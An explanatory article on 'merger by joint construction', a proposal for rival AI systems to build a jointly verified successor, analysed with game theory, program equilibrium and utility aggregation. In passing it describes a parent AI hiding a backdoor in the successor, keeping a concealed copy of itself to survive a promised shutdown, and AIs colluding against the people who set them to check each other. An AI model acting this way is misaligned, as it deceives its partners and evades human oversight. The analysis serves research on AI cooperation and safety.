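# How rival AIs could merge by jointly building a successor agent

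## The proposal and the problem it is meant to solve

Merger by joint construction is a proposed way for rival AI systems to end their rivalry. The rivals, called parent agents, agree on the goals of a new agent, the joint successor, and build it together while watching each other. They then hand it everything they control and shut down. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) posted an early version of the proposal, in *trade or merge?*, to SL4, a mailing list on the future of advanced AI. The full procedure followed in 2009.

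No AI systems have merged this way, even in an experiment. The closest example is a work of fiction in which American and Chinese AIs build a shared successor named Consensus-1. The arguments for and against the idea come from game theory, economics, and experience with smaller problems that resemble parts of it.

In most of those arguments, each parent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and the parent tries to make that number as high as possible on average. Two parents are rivals when their utility functions conflict enough that each would like the other's resources. Real AI systems may fit this idealization badly, but it lets us state exactly how much each parent values a deal.

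### Why a deal that both sides want can fail

Shutting down for good is a drastic way to make peace, so why wouldn't two intelligent rivals just sign a treaty? Dai uses an example of two countries to explain the difficulty. Both know that A would conquer B in a war with probability 0.9, and that the war would cost each side $1 trillion. An obvious settlement is to roll a ten-sided die instead of fighting. B submits if the die lands on any of nine faces, and A leaves B alone if it lands on the tenth. The odds are the same as in the war, and each side saves $1 trillion.

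This works if something forces both countries to respect the roll. If nothing does, A will attack even when the die comes up in B's favor, because it still has its army and a 0.9 chance of winning. Agreeing to roll therefore raises B's overall chance of being conquered from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

Dai put no value on the prize, but adding one shows how the whole settlement unravels. Say B's territory is worth $20 trillion to whoever ends up holding it, and both countries care only about expected money. In trillions of dollars:

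| | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17 | 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1 |
| Die roll, both sides respect it | 18 | 2 |
| Die roll, only B respects it | 19.7 | 0.1 |

Both countries prefer the second row to the first. But B can foresee the third row and would rather fight than end up there. B has no reason to respect a lost roll either, since submitting gets it nothing and fighting gets it 1 on average. Each country would ignore a roll that it lost, so they fight a war that both wanted to avoid.

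This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Defection is breaking the agreement for advantage, as A does when it attacks after losing the roll. A party's security level is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. It is 17 for A and 1 for B, because either can always fall back on fighting. The surplus from settling is the $2 trillion that the two would save between them by not fighting. When rivals settle by merging, the merger surplus is their total gain over staying rivals.

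Side payments don't make the deal work. B could submit without any roll in exchange for compensation, and any sum between $1 trillion and $3 trillion would leave both countries better off than war. But once A governs B, A can confiscate B's property, including the compensation.

If the territory were worth less than $10 trillion, B's one-in-ten chance of keeping it would not justify the cost of a war, so B would give in to A's demand and A would have no reason to share anything. The commitment problem, and any solution to it, therefore concerns rivals that can credibly threaten to hurt each other. A much stronger AI might just take what it wanted from a weak one.

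Dai's example assumes that the two countries have common knowledge of the odds and costs of war, meaning that each knows them exactly, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Their deal still collapses because nothing enforces it. This counts against a competing account of why bargains fail, on which wars happen only when the two sides disagree about who would win or what the fighting would cost. If that account were the whole story, AIs might need no special procedure, because they might be good at working out the odds together. They might also be good at deceiving each other about the odds, and it's not clear which ability would grow faster.

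Joint construction is meant to enforce an agreement between AIs, not to help them choose its terms. Dai's stated aim was to do without courts, and he left bargaining as a separate problem. Two AIs that can't agree on terms gain nothing from a perfect way to enforce them. Still, weak enforcement seems to explain a good deal of failed cooperation among humans. For example, academics could in principle agree to reward each other for working on the most important problems. They mostly reward published papers instead, plausibly because anyone can check whether a paper came out, and better bargaining would not change that.

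### Trading and merging

Companies face a version of this choice. Two firms that could gain from working together can either trade or merge, and Dai described this as a choice between two kinds of overhead. Firms that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging removes some of these costs but adds agency costs, which arise when people who are supposed to act for an organization act partly for themselves. Employees shirk, managers expand their departments for their own benefit, and the firm pays for monitoring and bureaucracy to limit this. Agency costs tend to get worse as firms grow.

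Trades can be harder to enforce than they seem, because cheating can be invisible. Dai (1999), in *Re: Merge Intel & Microsoft*, discussed such a case with the economist Robin Hanson, who had described a model in which merging the two companies brought benefits and no costs. The companies could instead stay separate and agree to coordinate their prices, but Hanson objected that this agreement would be hard to monitor. Intel could give the computer maker Dell a secret discount, or claim to give discounts that it wasn't giving, and Microsoft could do the same. He compared this to the pressures that break up cartels. A merged company has no partner to deceive in this way, though its employees might still deceive it.

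AIs, on Dai's argument, could have the merger without the employees. Two AIs create a third one that tries to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. If U_A and U_B are the parents' utility functions and w is a weight between 0 and 1, the successor maximizes

w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B.

A merged company has to keep supervising its managers because they have ambitions of their own. If the parent AIs build the third AI correctly, it has only the goals they specified, so they need to check it during construction but not supervise it afterward. Trading is still as burdensome for AIs as for anyone else, for as long as they trade. The balance that keeps human firms from merging endlessly would therefore shift toward merger.

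Dai argued qualitatively, without estimating either cost. His argument depends almost entirely on the check during construction, which has to be very good because it replaces years of supervision. He thought it much easier to verify a new AI as it is being built than to prove what code an existing one is running. That is plausible, but it is a separate claim from the economic argument, which fails without it.

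Dai concluded that if merging is this much more efficient than trading, any society of AIs may voluntarily merge until only one is left, a singleton that pursues a weighted average of the original AIs' goals. He also considered minds that can't merge but can modify themselves. They could all adopt the same combined utility function, which should work as well as a merger, provided that someone enforces the agreement and verifies that everyone made the change. A trusted third party could do that, but fewer outsiders remain as groups combine, and the last two groups have no third party to turn to.

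The last case is also the hard one for AIs. Two AIs that are each more powerful than any court or government have no higher authority to hold the stakes, so they need a way to merge that doesn't depend on a third party.

### From Freeman's procedure to secure joint construction

Tim Freeman, who also wrote on SL4, supplied most of that method while working on the narrower question of how one AI can prove to another what code it is running.

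The direct ways to verify A's program are weak. A can send B its source code, but nothing stops A from running a different program. B can ask to inspect A's hardware, but A controls that hardware and might feed false readings to B's instruments or swap the contents of its memory after the inspection. If A is spread over many data centers, there may be no single machine for B to inspect.

Freeman's way around this was for A to stop trying to prove anything about its present self. Suppose that A wants to convince B that it runs source code S. The procedure goes like this:

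1. A consents to let a new machine, A′, replace it.
2. A and B monitor the manufacture of A′ together, from start to finish.
3. During the manufacture, both of them observe that A′ will run S.
4. A gives all of its resources to A′ and shuts down.

B never learns what code A was running, and doesn't need to, because A′ now holds A's resources and B watched A′ being made. If B goes through the same process, each side will know its partner's code. Their promises to each other are then credible, because each can check in the other's code that it will keep a promise as long as its partner does.

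In 2009 Dai pointed out that a small change turns this proof of identity into a merger. A and B first agree on the code S and build A′ under joint watch as before. Then B also shuts down and gives its resources to A′, which now controls the resources of both parents. Dai knew of no standard name for the technology and called it "secure joint construction." Joint construction means building the successor in a process that every parent can watch and check, and the open question is whether that process is secure.

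Dai offered this as an alternative to AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion to assume that AIs have common knowledge of each other's source code and see what game theory follows. He conjectured that any cooperation possible under one assumption is possible under the other. He argued informally, though the conjecture can also be posed as a formal game, that AIs able to read each other's code would probably all rewrite themselves to use the same decision procedure, which would in effect make them one machine in several places. Dai preferred to assume a single machine because it is simpler. Separate machines have to keep recognizing each other and staying in agreement, while a merged machine can treat that as an engineering detail.

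Some people questioned what the merger added, since two AIs that interact are already, in a sense, one distributed process. Dai answered that the merger changes who controls the resources. Before it, two different programs each control their own, and afterwards one agreed program controls all of them. He compared it to two people who program a robot together, hand it their property and then die. It would be odd to say that nothing had changed because the two of them were a single system all along. The reply seems right as far as enforcement goes. In the example of the two countries, the deal failed because A still had an army after the die was rolled. After a merger, neither parent controls any resources it could use to break the agreement.

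In 2008 he had in mind a formula for combining the parents' beliefs and goals. By 2009 he thought cooperative game theory, the study of how parties divide gains when agreements are binding, was a better way to set the terms of the merger, because only a solution of that kind ensures that each AI gains enough to want to merge.

Dai acknowledged that he was simply assuming the necessary technology would exist. He also assumed that the parents don't mind ceasing to exist so long as their goals are served, which is more natural for an agent that cares only about outcomes than for one that values its own survival. More recently, Marcellino observed in *Joey Marcellino's Shortform* that an advanced AI's "source code" is likely to be a neural network, a mass of learned numbers rather than a program that someone wrote, and that formal proofs about it may not be computationally feasible. One reply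 was that this might not hold for superintelligences late in a period of rapid AI self-improvement, which could be built differently. If Marcellino is right, both parents could watch every step of the construction and still not know the finished agent's goals.

### The four stages, and what threatens each

The 2009 procedure has four stages: agreeing on the successor's design, building it under joint monitoring, transferring resources to it, and shutting down the original AIs. The stages fail in different ways, so a safeguard for one may not protect another.

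To agree on a design, the parents have to settle what the successor will value and how much weight each parent's goals get. At this stage, they may fail to reach an agreement or may base it on false information. Each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, or to misdescribe its utility function if that would shift the compromise in its favor. Even perfect enforcement in later stages would not correct an agreement distorted in this way.

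Building the successor brings two dangers. The first is that verification could miss a backdoor, a concealed feature that makes the successor serve one parent when a secret trigger appears. A parent might insert one through the design, the tools or the hardware. The second is hold-up, demanding better terms after the other side has made an investment it can't recover. If A has spent heavily on a factory that is useful only for building the successor, B can threaten to walk away unless its own weight rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

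When the parents transfer their resources to the successor, one may have to go first. If A transfers its assets and B then keeps its own, B faces a weakened opponent and may do better by attacking than by completing the merger. Humans often handle exchanges like this with escrow, in which a third party holds the assets until both sides have met agreed conditions, but two dominant AIs may have no third party they both trust. Dai suggested giving the successor a fallback. If B doesn't transfer, the successor acts exactly as A would have, and if A doesn't transfer, it acts as B would have. It carries out the cooperative plan only when both have transferred their resources. A then risks little by going first, as long as its resources are worth as much to the successor as to A and arrive before B can strike.

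The handover runs from the first transfer to the shutdown of the parents. It is at risk if one parent doesn't shut down entirely. A can switch off every machine that B knows about and still keep a hidden reserve of money or weapons, or a copy of itself on another server. Software is easy to copy and hide. B can see a known machine shut down, but it can't check machines it doesn't know about, and by the time a surviving copy of A reveals itself, B no longer exists to object.

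## What joint construction can enforce, shown as a game

Suppose none of these things goes wrong, so the parents build exactly the agent they agreed on and each hands over everything it has. Which agreements could they enforce? In the 2009 discussion, one participant asked Dai for a model precise enough to program in Python, because he was afraid of making hard-to-notice mistakes in an informal argument. Dai answered with a simple game.

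### The construction service

The game assumes a trusted service that builds machines:

1. Each player submits a program, as a string of text.
2. The service builds one machine for each distinct string, so two identical programs yield a single machine.
3. Each player either transfers its resources to the machine that runs its program or keeps them. A machine makes all the moves of any player that transferred to it.
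4. The machines, and any players that kept their resources, play the base game, which is whatever conflict the players faced to begin with.

Dai's base game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs (A's first), it looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

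Defecting gets a player more whatever the other player does, so without the service both defect and get 1. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Each player's security level, the most it can guarantee itself, is also 1, since a player that defects always gets at least that much.

Suppose both players submit the program "cooperate for both players if both transferred, and otherwise defect." If both transfer, each gets 3. If B submits the same program but keeps its resources, the machine defects for A, and B gets at most 1. If B submits a different program, the service builds two machines. A's machine defects because only A transferred to it, so B again gets at most 1. A faces the same choices, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium.

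Once the shared machine exists, the decision to transfer is a small game of its own. (A player that keeps its resources will defect.)

| | B transfers | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A transfers | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A keeps | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Transferring never leaves a player worse off here, and it gains them 2 if the other player also transfers. The service makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Both players keeping their resources is also an equilibrium, because a player who transfers alone gains nothing.

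The players could also submit a program that runs a lottery. For example, the machine could cooperate for both players with probability 1/3, and cooperate for A but defect for B with probability 2/3. A's expected payoff is then 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 0 = 1, and B's is 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 5, or about 4.33. If either player backs out, the machine defects on behalf of the other, so the player who backed out gets at most 1. This lopsided deal is also an equilibrium, because A would gain nothing by backing out and B would lose more than 3. A is indifferent at these odds, but raising the first probability to 0.4 gives A 1.2 and B 4.2, so both strictly prefer the deal to backing out.

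A has no move left after the transfer, so it can't ignore a lottery it has lost. In Dai's example of the two countries, the loser could still ignore the die roll.

Swapping the players' roles in the lottery gives A 4.33 and B 1, and infinitely many deals lie in between, including one that gives each player 3. A program that defects for both players is also an equilibrium. The service enforces whichever deal the players bring to it but doesn't help them choose one.

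### Two games with the same outcomes

Others in the discussion defined two games to test Dai's conjecture that merging allows the same cooperation as reading source code. Each game can be built on any finite two-player base game.

In the merge game, each player names a joint plan and a fallback strategy. If both name the same plan, they get that plan's payoffs. If the plans differ, each plays its own fallback in the base game.

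In the source-swapping game, each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input, always halts, and outputs a strategy for the base game.

It matters what counts as a plan. At first a plan was just one strategy for each player, so if both players randomized, they did so independently. That is enough for the lottery above, in which A always cooperates and only B's move is random. It isn't enough for a conflict that Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, use as an example:

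| | B fights | B relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| A fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| A relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

A fair deal is to toss a coin for who relinquishes, which gives each player an expected payoff of 5. If the players instead randomize independently, they will sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. When each fights with probability p, each player's expected payoff is 2p² + 10p(1 − p) = 10p − 8p², which has a maximum of 3.125 at p = 5/8.

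The coin toss is a correlated plan, meaning a probability distribution over pairs of moves. Dai saw no reason why the parents couldn't program a joint machine with a correlated plan, so the merge game now allows such plans. With that change, an outcome is an equilibrium of the merge game exactly when it gives each player at least its security level. The same condition determines the equilibrium outcomes of the source-swapping game.

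The proof rests on two facts about security levels. By definition, A has a safe strategy that earns it at least its security level whatever B does. B has a punishing strategy that holds A to that level whatever A does. This second fact is the minimax theorem, and it requires that players can randomize. In matching pennies, A wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If A has to show its coin first, it can guarantee only −1, and if it moves second it always gets 1. When both players toss their coins, A's expected payoff is 0 whether it moves first or second.

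The rest takes three steps:

1. No equilibrium gives a player less than its security level. In the merge game, A can name a plan that B has no chance of naming (there are infinitely many) and use its safe strategy as the fallback. In the source-swapping game, A can submit a program that ignores its input and plays the safe strategy. A would switch to one of these from anything worse, and so would B.
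2. The merge game supports every plan that gives both players at least their security levels. Both name the plan, with the punishing strategy as the fallback. If A names a different plan, it faces B's punishment and gets at most its security level, so it gains nothing. Changing only the fallback makes no difference while the plans match.
3. The source-swapping game supports the same plans. Both players submit the same program with a number attached, which each draws at random from 0 to n − 1. If the two texts match apart from the number, the programs add the numbers, divide by n, and use the remainder to select a pair of moves from the plan. If the texts don't match, the program plays the punishing strategy. For the coin toss, n is 2. A remainder of 0 means that A fights and B relinquishes, and a remainder of 1 means the reverse. B's number is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the remainder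 is too, whatever A picks. A can't tilt the lottery, and submitting any other program gets it at most its security level.

So the two games support the same outcomes, apart from a technicality about probabilities that aren't multiples of 1/n. Letting the players draw any real number between 0 and 1 removes this exception.

Dai noticed that the third step needs both players to submit at the same time. If B sees A's number first, B can choose its own number to win every toss. Sealed envelopes would solve this, and Kalai and colleagues describe a cryptographic substitute. Each player publishes a large integer that is the product of either two or three primes, and the lottery depends on whether both players chose the same number of factors. Nobody else can feasibly factor the integer, but its owner can reveal the factors later. In the merge game, the joint machine can draw the number itself,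 but the parents must then trust its source of randomness.

A weakness of the proof is that it doesn't limit how much punishing a rival can harm the punisher, so the result is most convincing where that harm is small. This doesn't matter in the two games above, because defecting against a defector and fighting a fighter are the best replies anyway. In other conflicts, holding a rival to its security level might require a ruinous war, and B may doubt that A would start one. A machine that already holds A's resources would carry out the threat. But if B submits a different program, A can see two machines where it expected one, and can decide not to transfer its resources to a machine that is about to ruin A.

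### Program equilibrium and the commitment folk theorem

Much of this mathematics already existed. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied a game in which players submit programs that can read each other, and called a Nash equilibrium of that game a program equilibrium. His program for the prisoner's dilemma compares the two programs' texts, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) traces the basic trick to work from the 1980s.

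Tennenholtz also proved that, for any number of players, programs can support any payoffs the players could reach by randomizing independently, provided each gets at least its security level. In the coin-toss example, this allows at most 3.125 each. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to correlated play for two players, which raises the payoff to 5. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) draws the same contrast between the two theorems, then builds a model in which payoffs shrink the longer programs take to run.

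Kalai and colleagues use a construction that is almost identical to the merge game. Each player submits a plan, a fallback, and a number between 0 and 1. If the plans match, the fractional part of the sum of the two numbers selects the moves. Otherwise, both players use their fallbacks. A player can also opt out by submitting a special symbol, so every commitment is voluntary.

Opting out guarantees a player only its security level, the most it can be sure of getting whatever the other player does. This can be less than it would have had with no mechanism. In another of the paper's examples, two players each want a single indivisible item, such as custody of a child. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 3 and the other gets 2. If both insist or both yield, each gets 0. In an ordinary equilibrium where one insists and the other yields, each player gets at least 2,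 but the security level is only 1.2. The theorem therefore allows bargains that leave a player worse off than it would have been without the mechanism.

Conitzer and Oesterheld object that equilibria based on identical programs are fragile, because two AIs built for different purposes will have different code. This seems much less of a problem for joint construction, because the parents submit the text of a successor they have already negotiated rather than their own code, and they can compare copies before submitting.

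AIs that stay separate have to check each other in a more flexible way. One method uses proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, analyze a program that cooperates only if it finds a sufficiently short proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the length limit is generous enough, two copies of this program find the proofs and cooperate, even though each copy's cooperation depends on the other's. Another method uses simulation. A program cooperates 1% of the time regardless of its opponent, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that programs of this kind can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem, even with two players. So merging and reading source code can enforce the same bargains when programs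 can compare texts, but AIs that relied on simulating each other might miss some of them.

Some experiments have tested how well AIs read each other's programs, though none have studied merging. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden. In a second experiment, AI agents wrote programs to play each other and could rewrite them after reading their opponent's last one. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. These results are mildly encouraging, but the programs were short and written in Python, which makes them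 far easier to understand than a neural network.

Duclaux and colleagues also model programs that receive only a probability for each program their opponent might be. The model reduces to ordinary program equilibrium when these beliefs are always certain and correct, and to the base game when they carry no information. In their experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. They see this partly as a warning, because the cooperating AIs might be colluding against the people who set them to check each other. For a merger, the result suggests that imperfect verification could support some deals but not others.

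All but one of these models assume that the players know each other's payoffs. The exception, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, covers players with private information, including cases where they reach an efficient deal only if each can reveal its information on condition that the other does too. Rival AIs would probably have a lot of private information, so they would face a harder problem than the one the basic result covers.

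### Whether two agreeing AIs are already one

The objection that two interacting AIs are already one distributed process has a later, more precise version. For any strategy that two AIs that can communicate choose together, we can describe a single AI that would have chosen the same strategy, so it is meaningless to count them as two.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a merger changes what happens and not only how we describe it. Before the merger, A and B both defect and get 1 each. We could call the pair a single agent, but it would not be maximizing a weighted average of the two utility functions, because mutual cooperation scores 3 on any such average and mutual defection scores only 1. After the merger, the successor can choose mutual cooperation. This fits Dai's reply that the merger changes who controls the resources. Communication alone would not have been enough, since each player could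 promise to cooperate and then defect.

The critics are right about the narrower case where A and B can already prove their code to each other. A and B can then reach the same outcomes without merging, as the equivalence of the two games shows. One critic said he would agree with Dai if the claim was only that a supervised merger is another way of making enforceable promises about source code, and that does seem to be Dai's claim.

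### Whether a proof of source code needs consent

Suppose A could prove to B what code it was running, whether or not B wanted to see the proof. A could then rewrite itself to accept only the deal that gives A 4.2 and B 1.2, and to defect otherwise, and prove to B that it had done so. B would get 1.2 by taking the deal and at most 1 by refusing, so it would take the deal. Whichever AI did this first would get most of the gains, and the other would have been better off if the proof had never reached it.

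Dai concluded that one party can prove its source code to another only if both consent. He imagined a trusted device that takes a string from each party. The device reports success to both only if the strings match and are the source code of the party offering the proof. The other party can refuse by entering a different string.

One participant replied that consent was not enough, because B could agree to the proof and then not be there when the message arrived. A's program would then expect cooperation while B's program treated A as a defector. On this view, both sides have to know that the exchange succeeded, know that the other knows, and so on. To get close to that, Dai suggested that the two programs send each other ones and zeros over an encrypted channel, and that each treat the other as a partner only after receiving some large number of ones in time. Their owners can cut the channel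 but can't read it, so to cheat, an owner would have to guess the moment when one program had counted enough ones and the other hadn't. The chance of guessing right shrinks as the required number grows. Dai thought merging might avoid the problem altogether, though he wasn't sure that merging had no equivalent problem.

Another reply was that B gives in only if it accepts any offer that beats its fallback. If B is known to reject lopsided offers, A has no reason to make one. This works for B only if A learns B's policy before committing. If both AIs commit to harsh terms without knowing the other's policy, they will end up with 1 each.

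The construction service requires consent, because no player can create a joint machine alone. But it can't stop A from binding itself beforehand by some other means, and it would then enforce the lopsided deal. Freeman's procedure gives B some protection, because the proof works only if B watches the manufacture, and B can choose to stay away. It's unclear whether a very capable AI could convince its rival that it had stayed ignorant.

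### What the model assumes

The positive results for the construction service depend on three assumptions, and the prisoner's dilemma shows what is at stake in each:

- The service builds a machine that runs exactly the program the players submitted. If the machine secretly cooperated for A and defected for B, A would get 0, which is less than it could have had by refusing to take part.
- The machine can tell who has transferred. If B could fake a transfer, the machine would cooperate for A while B kept its own move and defected, again leaving A with 0 and B with 5.
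- The players have no resources outside the game, so the payoffs are final. If B kept a weapon that the model leaves out, it could collect its 3 and then attack the successor for A's share.

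## Agreeing on what the successor will want

Before the parents can build a successor, they have to write down its goals. A parent will sign only if it expects to do at least as well by merging as by refusing. The goals also have to be precise enough for both parents to check the successor against them. "Divide the galaxy fairly" would be too vague, because both parents could sign it and mean different things by "fairly".

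The parents should also want terms that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other terms would give one parent more without giving the other less. Pareto optimality isn't enough by itself. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a machine serving only the first of two players is Pareto-optimal, though the second would hardly agree to it.

### Weighted sums

Dai's original suggestion was that the successor should maximize w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B. A theorem from economics seems to leave the parents no alternative. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was concerned with how a society should combine its members' interests, but the mathematics is the same if we read "society" as the successor. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives three conditions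 for the theorem. Applied to a merger, they are:

1. Each parent ranks gambles by their expected utility.
2. The successor also ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function.
3. If both parents find one gamble at least as good as another, so does the successor. If one of them also strictly prefers it, so does the successor.

The successor therefore ranks gambles by a weighted sum of the parents' utility functions, with a positive weight on each. Greaves mainly discusses whether this result supports utilitarianism, which philosophers still dispute. The parents can ignore that dispute because they only want an agent that serves their own goals.

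A and B also have to agree on units, because a utility function, like a temperature scale, has no natural zero or unit. A could multiply all its numbers by 10 and still describe the same preferences, but if the weight w stayed at 0.5, the successor would then give A's goals ten times as much influence relative to B's. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until the text also fixes the scale of each utility function.

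Greaves mentions two more relevant doubts about the conditions. Some critics question whether a ranking made for a group should obey expected utility theory at all. Others accept that a group should respect its members' tastes but see no reason to defer to their factual beliefs. The theorem avoids factual disagreements by having everyone rank the same gambles with the same probabilities. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, found an example of each problem soon after proposing the weighted average.

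### A goal that only one parent can reach

In his first example, A wants to turn the universe into paperclips and B wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a payoff of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed if they mean roughly the same thing by "accessible universe", which their agreement would have to define. Both could fail, either by fighting a ruinous war or by converting 50% each, so they have something to gain from a deal.

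Dai gave no probabilities for this example, so suppose that in a war, A would reach its goal with probability 0.48 and B with probability 0.27, and otherwise both would fail. A successor with their combined resources would be much more likely to reach whichever goal it pursued.

| | A's chance of success | B's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Successor makes paperclips | 0.96 | 0 |
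| Successor makes staples | 0 | 0.90 |
| Lottery, 60% paperclips and 40% staples | 0.576 | 0.36 |

A successor with equal weights makes only paperclips, because 0.96 is greater than 0.90. B can predict this, and it refuses to merge because it expects 0 from the merger and 0.27 from war.

Adjusting the weights doesn't help. The successor makes only paperclips if w is above about 0.484 and only staples if w is below that. At exactly that value it is indifferent between the two, and the slightest change in the odds would make it prefer one.

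The lottery in the last row would suit both parents, but a weighted-sum successor would never choose to run it. An agent that maximizes expected utility values a gamble at the average value of its prizes, which can't exceed the value of the best prize. With equal weights, a coin toss between the two goals is worth less to the successor than making paperclips for certain. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into an "irrational" one, and that we need a broader definition of rationality.

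The example doesn't quite prove that conclusion, because the parents can run the lottery over the weights before the successor starts. Suppose they agree to set w to 1 with probability r and to 0 otherwise. A then expects 0.96 × r, which is better than war if r is above 0.5. B expects 0.90 × (1 − r), which is better than war if r is below 0.7. Any r in between makes merging better than war for both parents, and the successor is an ordinary maximizer with fixed weights. Only the parents' plan as a whole is unusual, because they jointly prefer a lottery to either of its outcomes.

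Dai wrote that each AI would want close to a 50% chance of success. That fits evenly matched rivals, but in general a parent only needs better odds than it would have without the merger. He also assumed that the AIs know beforehand which goal is easier. If neither had any idea, a weighted sum could itself serve as a lottery, since each parent would have some chance of having the easier goal.

The successor should take control of the parents' resources, then draw its weights, and only then adopt its goals. If the parents hold the draw while they still control their own resources, the loser can walk away, as the losing country could in Dai's die-roll example. If they leave the draw to a successor that already has its weights, it has no reason to hold it. Critch's model includes a similar step, in which the machine can generate random numbers before it receives any input, use them to choose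 one of several policies, and then follow that policy permanently. To stop either parent from rigging the draw, each could contribute a secret number, as in the source-swapping game.

Many mergers wouldn't need a lottery. In an example of Critch's, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30, so the second half is worth less than the first. If the weight on Alice's utility is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot splits the cake evenly. Lotteries matter when goals are all-or-nothing, or when a parent values its billionth paperclip as much as its first. When fixed weights can't pick out the exact deal the parents want, Critch suggests that a tiny adjustment to their utility functions might be enough.

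### When the parents disagree about the facts

Dai's other example involves an alien safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, anyone may try to open it the next day for $1 per combination. Two AIs each value the contents at 3 and could use the dollar for something else worth 2. Each is 90% sure that it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ because they started from different priors, the probabilities an agent assigns before it sees any evidence.

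If the AIs stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its guess, which is more than the 2 it gets from leaving the safe alone. If they merge into a successor that averages their priors, the successor gives each guess a probability of only 0.45. It expects 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from trying either one, so it leaves the safe alone. Both parents can foresee this, so they refuse to merge. Neither parent has an all-or-nothing goal, and the deal fails only because the successor would act on averaged beliefs that neither parent holds.

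Critch's 2017 paper offers a way around this. He asked what a machine must do to be Pareto-optimal for two players who disagree about how the world works, when each judges the machine by its own beliefs. He assumed the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account.

He used the cake example again to show what changes when beliefs differ. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the color. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet because each expects to win it.

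If the robot maximizes the weighted sum after seeing the cake, no fixed weights can produce this bet. Bob always gets everything if Alice's weight is below 1/3, and Alice always does if it is above 2/3. In between, they split the cake and get 20 each. At exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could let the color break the tie, but Alice would still get at most 20. The same goes for Bob at 2/3. Every fixed weight leaves at least one of them worse off than the bet.

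Critch proved that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights w_A and w_B, the machine always chooses the action that maximizes

w_A × P_A × E_A + w_B × P_B × E_B.

Here P_A is the probability that A's beliefs assigned to the machine's observations so far, given its past actions. E_A is the utility that A would expect from the action, given those observations and the machine's later plans. P_B and E_B are the same quantities for B. The machine uses each parent's own beliefs to judge what is good for that parent, and shifts weight toward the parent whose beliefs better predicted its observations.

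If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 and the robot sees red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, and splitting it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, so the robot gives it all to Alice.

The proof uses an imaginary coin. If it lands heads, the world works as A believes and only A's utility counts. If it lands tails, the world works as B believes and only B's utility counts. Critch showed that a policy is Pareto-optimal for the two players exactly when it is the best policy for a single agent who faces this situation, with the coin biased according to the starting weights. As evidence comes in, that agent updates its estimate of how the coin landed, which shifts the weights. If the players have the same beliefs, evidence never shifts the weights, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's weighted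 sum.

The same idea applies to the safe. The successor tries both combinations, spending $1 of each parent's contribution, and uses the contents for the goals of whichever parent guessed right. By its own beliefs, each parent expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from its dollar, as it would if it acted alone. Neither parent then has a reason to refuse over the safe, so they can merge and gain any other benefits of ending their rivalry.

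The parents can't both be right. By their averaged beliefs, the two attempts have a total value of 2.7 and use up $2 that could have done 4 units of good elsewhere, so an outsider might reasonably call this a waste. But the parents will decide whether to merge based on their own beliefs.

Critch's formula can also affect much more than how the contents of a safe are divided. If A's combination works and B had given that a probability of 0.001, A's weight grows by a factor of 900 relative to B's. The successor would then favor A's goals in everything it does, including matters unrelated to the safe. B would have accepted this in advance because it thought the outcome almost impossible. A parent that worried about mistakes in its own reasoning might prefer to bet only the safe's contents, even if that meant giving up some expected gains.

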